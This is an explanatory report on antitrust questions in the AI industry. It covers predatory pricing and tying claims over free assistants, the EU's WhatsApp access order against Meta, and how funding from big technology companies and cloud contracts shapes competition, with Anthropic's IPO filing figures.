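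A rival that sues Google or Meta over a free assistant first has to define the market. If AI assistants are a separate market, both companies compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and neither is clearly dominant. An authority would probably measure shares by users or usage, since sales are a poor measure when the product is free. If assistants belong to the same market as search, the case that Google is dominant is much stronger, because an American court has already found it to be a monopolist in search. But that wider market would also include the questions people take to ChatGPT instead of Google, which would lower Google's share.

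The European rule on linked markets gives the rival another way to make its case. The rule fits Google fairly well, because many people use both search and assistants, and OpenAI competes in both. The rival would still have to show that Google is a leading supplier of assistants and that search gives it a favored position. The rule fits Meta less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not compete with it in social media.

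The next step is to compare revenue with cost. Suppose an assistant has 100 users. Ninety of them pay nothing, and each costs the company $1 a month in inference. The other ten each pay $20 a month and cost $6. Training and equipment used only for the assistant cost another $80.

| What the authority compares | Monthly revenue | Monthly cost | Result in the EU if the company is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
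| Free users alone, inference only | $0 | $90 | Predatory |
| All users, inference only | $200 | $150 | Above avoidable cost |
| All users, with training and equipment | $200 | $230 | Predatory if part of a plan to reduce competition |

The outcome of a case can depend on which users are counted. The European Commission may compare revenue with costs for all customers together or for separate groups, depending on the circumstances. For a service that gives most people a free version and sells a better one to the rest, counting everyone together seems fairer, because some free users later become subscribers. If the service carries advertisements, the revenue from them should count too.

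It is less certain whether the company could also count the spillover value in its search business. The Commission compares a dominant company with a hypothetical rival that is equally efficient but lacks the advantages of dominance. Such a rival would not earn the extra search profit, so the Commission has a good reason to leave that profit out.

If the price is below long-run incremental cost but above avoidable cost, the Commission needs evidence of a plan to remove competitors, such as internal emails or threats to rivals. Zuckerberg's remark about funding Muse from advertising would not be enough, because it is only about how Meta pays for the assistant.

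In the United States, the rival could fail to prove below-cost pricing if the court looks at all users together and counts only inference costs. If it succeeds, it must also show how the defendant would recoup its losses. Higher subscription prices or more advertising in the assistant could recover them, but only if competitors became too weak to win users back. That may be hard to show, because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised very large sums and anyone can download capable open models.

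The rival has a better argument against Google, which is that free Gemini protects high prices for search advertising, much as Brown & Williamson's generic cigarettes allegedly protected the prices of its brands. Google's large share of search would let it keep most of the gain. But the rival would need a court that accepts recoupment in another market, and evidence that Gemini's being free, and not just its quality, was likely to keep competitors weak. Meta's plan to earn commissions on purchases does not depend on competitors leaving, so a claim against Muse would probably fail on recoupment. In the EU, it would probably fail earlier, on the question of dominance.

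### When tying is the stronger claim

A tying claim avoids most of these difficulties. The European Commission has to show that the two products are separate, that the company dominates the market for the main product, that customers cannot get that product without the other, and that the arrangement is capable of excluding rivals. It does not need to calculate the cost of an AI answer or show that the company dominates the market for assistants. The third condition can be met even if the added product is free and customers can ignore or uninstall it.

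A tying case is harder to make when the assistant is free. The guidelines call for a closer look at the effects when the added product costs nothing and people can easily get alternatives, and anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser. But the Commission decided in November 2024 that Meta had unlawfully tied Facebook Marketplace, a free classified ads service, to its social network.

Tying is therefore the stronger claim when the company builds its assistant into a dominant product and users cannot remove it or choose another. An assistant with its own button in a messaging app is probably a separate product, because many people seek out assistants on their own. ProMarket reports that more than 43 percent of Google searches returned an AI summary as of May 2026. These summaries are harder to treat as a separate product, because Google can argue that a summary is a better search result.

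American courts may be more cautious. In the *Microsoft* case of 2001, which concerned the Internet Explorer browser built into Windows, an appeals court held that judges should weigh the benefits of adding functions to platform software against the harm. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) describes AI competition as more fluid than browser competition, partly because innovation is continuous and skilled staff can move between companies. That would make it harder to prove that a built-in assistant shuts rivals out. But the remedy for tying is easier to defend, because a court can order the company to offer a choice of assistants without making anyone pay.

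No complaint or ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the price of an AI product is predatory. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Antitrust Watchdog Flags Algorithmic Collusion Risk, Urges Self-Audits* reports that 22 percent of Indian AI startups in a study for the competition authority pointed to predatory pricing as a risk. This figure reflects opinion and does not show that any company priced below cost. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes an American lawsuit that accuses the companies of reducing the value of subscriptions by agreeing to slow AI development.

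The most advanced European case on AI assistants concerns access to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, which left Meta AI as the only one available there. Quartz (2026) reports that complaints from three companies, including the developer of the Poke.com assistant, led to an investigation that December. Meta readmitted rivals for a fee in March 2026, but the European Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban.

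On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier access within five days, and Meta said it would appeal (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). It rests on a provisional finding that Meta dominates messaging apps and refused access to a system it had previously opened to others. The Commission did not have to determine what Meta AI costs to run or whether advertising pays for it, because the objection was that the price Meta charged its rivals was too high.

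## What funding from other businesses does to competition in AI

A company that funds AI with profits from its other businesses may end up with fewer competitors without breaking any law. Critics of the big technology companies argue that this is likely because frontier AI requires a great deal of money before it earns any, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can draw on their other businesses for it. In the critics' view, rivals cannot raise as much, so they eventually leave the market or come to depend on one of the four.

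The first two steps of this argument are well supported. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 against operating expenses of $12.65 billion. The four big companies' combined operating profit in one quarter of 2026 was about ten times those expenses. The dispute is over whether rivals can raise the money and what they must give up to get it.

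### When a long purse wins

The economist Lester Telser examined the idea in a 1966 article, *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse*. Suppose two equally efficient firms fight a price war that costs each $1 billion a year. One has $10 billion and the other has $2 billion, so the poorer firm runs out of money after two years. But if that firm would be worth $5 billion after the war, a lender has good reason to fund it. The richer firm can foresee this and has little reason to start the war. Larger cash reserves therefore give a firm an advantage only if outside investors will not fund an equally efficient rival.

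Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained in 1990 why investors might refuse. In their model, investors cannot verify a firm's profit, so its managers could keep the money and report a loss. Investors protect themselves by cutting off funds after a poor result. That gives a richer competitor a reason to cause one, for example by cutting its own prices. In simplified form, the attack pays if

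*d* × *r* × *G* > *c*

where *c* is what the attack costs the richer firm, *d* is how much it raises the chance of a poor result, *r* is how much a poor result lowers the chance of new funding, and *G* is the gain if the rival leaves.

Suppose an attack on a rival costs $1 billion, raises the rival's chance of a bad year from 30 to 70 percent, and would bring in $5 billion if the rival left the market. If the rival's investors always refinance it after a good year and never after a bad one, the attacker's expected gain is 0.4 × $5 billion, or $2 billion, which is more than the attack costs. If they still refinance 60 percent of the time after a bad year, the expected gain falls to $0.8 billion, which is less than the cost. Patient investors can therefore protect a company from attack, but they lose some of their control over its managers.

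### Whether the independent labs can raise the money

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, which it updated in November, gives the best evidence so far.

| Anthropic, in billions of dollars | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 42 | 80.7 | 23.3 |
| Part of net loss due to revaluation | About 34 | 72.4 | Most of it |

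Anthropic's enormous net losses are mostly an accounting effect. The company raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If $1 billion of notes can be exchanged for shares now worth $5 billion, Anthropic records a loss of $4 billion, although no cash leaves the company. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the half-year loss to such changes in value. These losses do not reduce what Anthropic can spend on AI. The other shareholders bear these losses because they end up with a smaller part of the company.

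Anthropic had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That looks better than recent figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so other companies pay for the buildings and chips up front.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons: it bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

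Price competition did less damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue, which still rose by $5.4 billion. Owning data centers may therefore be a bigger advantage at present than being able to sell at a loss.

Investors have been very willing to fund Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had raised $65 billion of the total in May 2026, after its largest annual operating loss. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering in November brought in a record $81.3 billion. About $79 billion of this went to the company before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders. In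 the terms of Bolton and Scharfstein's model, *r* has been low for Anthropic, because heavy losses did not stop investors from funding it.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and in March 2026 it announced a $122 billion round. The second included up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027.

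Large profits have not reliably produced leading models. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) place OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier. Google has both large profits and leading models, but Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also earn far more than the independent labs and do not lead.

The claim that rivals cannot raise comparable sums has so far been false for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may still be true of smaller labs. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a personal assistant, but turned to business software in March 2024 after Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.

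Investors could also lose patience. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Ortutay puts the amount due in the next twelve months at $70 billion, about what Anthropic would take in if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can often leave at short notice. If growth stalled, Anthropic would need new money when investors had the most reason to withhold it.

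Outside money can also be expensive. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9% a year, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to about $1.56 billion in five years.

### Investors who are also suppliers and competitors

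Critics reasonably reply that the independent labs got some of their money from the companies they compete with. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and offer its models to their cloud customers, while also selling AI models of their own.

| In billions of dollars | Invested in Anthropic | Further funding on offer | Anthropic's minimum cloud spending |
|---|---|---|---|
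| Amazon | 18 by June 2026 | Up to 15 | 110.0 |
| Google | 10 in 2026, plus earlier sums | Up to 20 | 121.3 |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) takes the figure for Amazon's investment from the company's own accounts. The investments in the table come to $28 billion, about a fifth of what Anthropic had raised before going public. They probably mattered more than that share suggests, because Amazon put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, when Anthropic had much less revenue. Baker argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) that backing from such large companies also made other investors more willing to invest.

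Much of this money comes back as cloud revenue. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on AWS. At AWS's overall operating margin of about 39 percent, Amazon pays roughly $3 billion to provide the computing and books $2 billion in profit, so in effect its shares cost $3 billion. But Amazon gains this discount only if it could not have sold the same computing to someone else, and the high price of short-term computing suggests that it could have.

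Baker says that a "substantial portion" of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet comes directly or indirectly from them. Their direct funding would cover only 27 percent of the minimum Anthropic owes them, even if Anthropic drew all $63 billion on offer and spent every dollar with the two companies. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

An investment like Amazon's in Anthropic is not strictly a cross-subsidy, because the money leaves the firm and buys shares at a price that outside investors also pay. Baker estimates that about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rising value of its Anthropic stake.

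The contracts nevertheless limit Anthropic's freedom. Its minimum payments to the three cloud companies total $276.2 billion, including $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes this money even if it uses less computing. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the agreements only if a supplier seriously breaches them, though it can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

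Ownership itself gives the investors little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by the company's strategic business partners. The funding terms could give them more influence. Google can defer part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, this kind of funding makes it profitable for a competitor to attack, and here the competitor is also the investor. Google could in theory cut the price of Gemini to reduce Anthropic's revenue, then hold back money. There is no evidence that it has tried. The threat is also weak, because Anthropic has just raised $79 billion elsewhere and Google would be hurting one of its largest cloud customers.

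Cloud companies also depend on the AI labs. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at face value, including some that customers can cancel. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion, including $250 billion with Microsoft and about $300 billion with Oracle. A cloud company that mistreated OpenAI or Anthropic would put a large part of its expected revenue at risk.

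The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied these arrangements before they reached their present size. Its staff report of January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors received rights to a share of revenue or profit, and in some cases consultation rights or a degree of exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

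The FTC staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, raise the cost of switching to another cloud, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

### Three assessments

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the AI market favors companies that already control computing, data and access to users. A startup with an excellent model may still need Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it and help sell it. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman take a similar view and want governments to act before the market consolidates further.

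In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Barnett sees little ground for intervention at this stage. He describes the partnerships as an efficient division of labor, in which the platforms supply money and computing and the labs expertise. Most labs work with several platforms, which makes it hard for one platform to shut out the others' partners. Barnett also points out that Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones.

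Anthropic's filing supports Barnett on the number of partners. But a lab with three suppliers can still find it expensive to leave any of them. Anthropic, for example, is due to pay Amazon about $11 billion a year until 2036. Nokia's fall is weaker evidence, because Apple and Google, which displaced it in phones, were already large and profitable.

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training the best model is very expensive, but a competitor can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They also argue that user data matters less now that labs increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its correct answers. A company with more users does not automatically get a better model. Some market power may also be useful, because the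 hope of high profits encourages firms to innovate.

The cheap followers only partly limit what the leaders can charge. Anthropic took in $17 billion in a quarter while people could download capable models for free, so many customers will pay for something better. Goldstein and Salib's list of followers also includes Meta and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese retail and cloud group Alibaba, so other businesses fund some of the competition their argument relies on.

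Their essay does not resolve the disagreement with AI Now, because they deliberately leave out companies that own several layers of the industry, such as chips, data centers and models. A market can have many competing models and still depend on three or four cloud companies.

Whatever the effect on prices, researchers in AI governance also worry that if a few firms build all the leading general-purpose AI, a small number of people will decide how to test it, what it refuses to do and when it is safe to release. More competitors would spread those decisions among more people, but could also push each firm to spend less time on safety.

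### The Google search ruling

An American judge has relied on the financial strength of AI companies in deciding an antitrust case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale, writing that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google, in money and technology, than almost any search company had been in decades.

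Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to have its products set as the default. The ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini was meant to stop Google from using in AI the methods that had protected it in search.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal the next month. Google argued that the court, in finding against it, gave too little weight to fast innovation and competition from well-funded startups. It also argued that having to share data would endanger users' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products.

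The later funding of OpenAI and Anthropic supports Mehta's view that AI companies can afford to compete. It gives less support to Google's objection, because Mehta's monopoly finding concerned conduct mostly from before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic is also an imperfect example of an independent challenger, because Google owns part of it.

### Proposals for new rules

Regulators could require large technology companies to publish separate accounts for AI, as they have long required of some utilities. Investors and competitors could then see whether a product like the Gemini app covers its costs. The main difficulty is that reported profit would depend largely on the rules for dividing shared costs, so companies would lobby over those rules.

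A stricter proposal is to limit transfers between a company's divisions, or to separate them entirely. This would stop Meta from using advertising profits to pay for Muse, but it would also weaken a new competitor to ChatGPT and Claude, and users would probably lose a free product. A limit makes most sense where there is good evidence that the subsidized product is driving out rivals. For AI assistants, there is not yet good evidence of this.

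Other proposals address AI labs' dependence on the cloud companies. A ban on discrimination would require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to treat AI labs that compete with them as well as they treat other customers. Narechania and Sitaraman favor such rules. But equal treatment can interfere with useful contracts. A lab that promises to buy computing for ten years helps pay for a new data center and can reasonably expect a lower price than one that may leave next month. A regulator would have to decide which customers are comparable and how much computing a cloud company may keep for its own research when supply is scarce.

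Data portability would let people and businesses take their data to a competitor. Someone who has used an assistant for years could move its record of their preferences and past conversations to another one. That would make it harder for a company to attract users with a free product and then raise the price once they are reluctant to leave. The main risk is to privacy and security, since such records can contain medical details, passwords and information about other people. Portability would be less help to a lab that wants to change cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, could move its data and models away from Amazon but would still owe the rest of the $110 billion.
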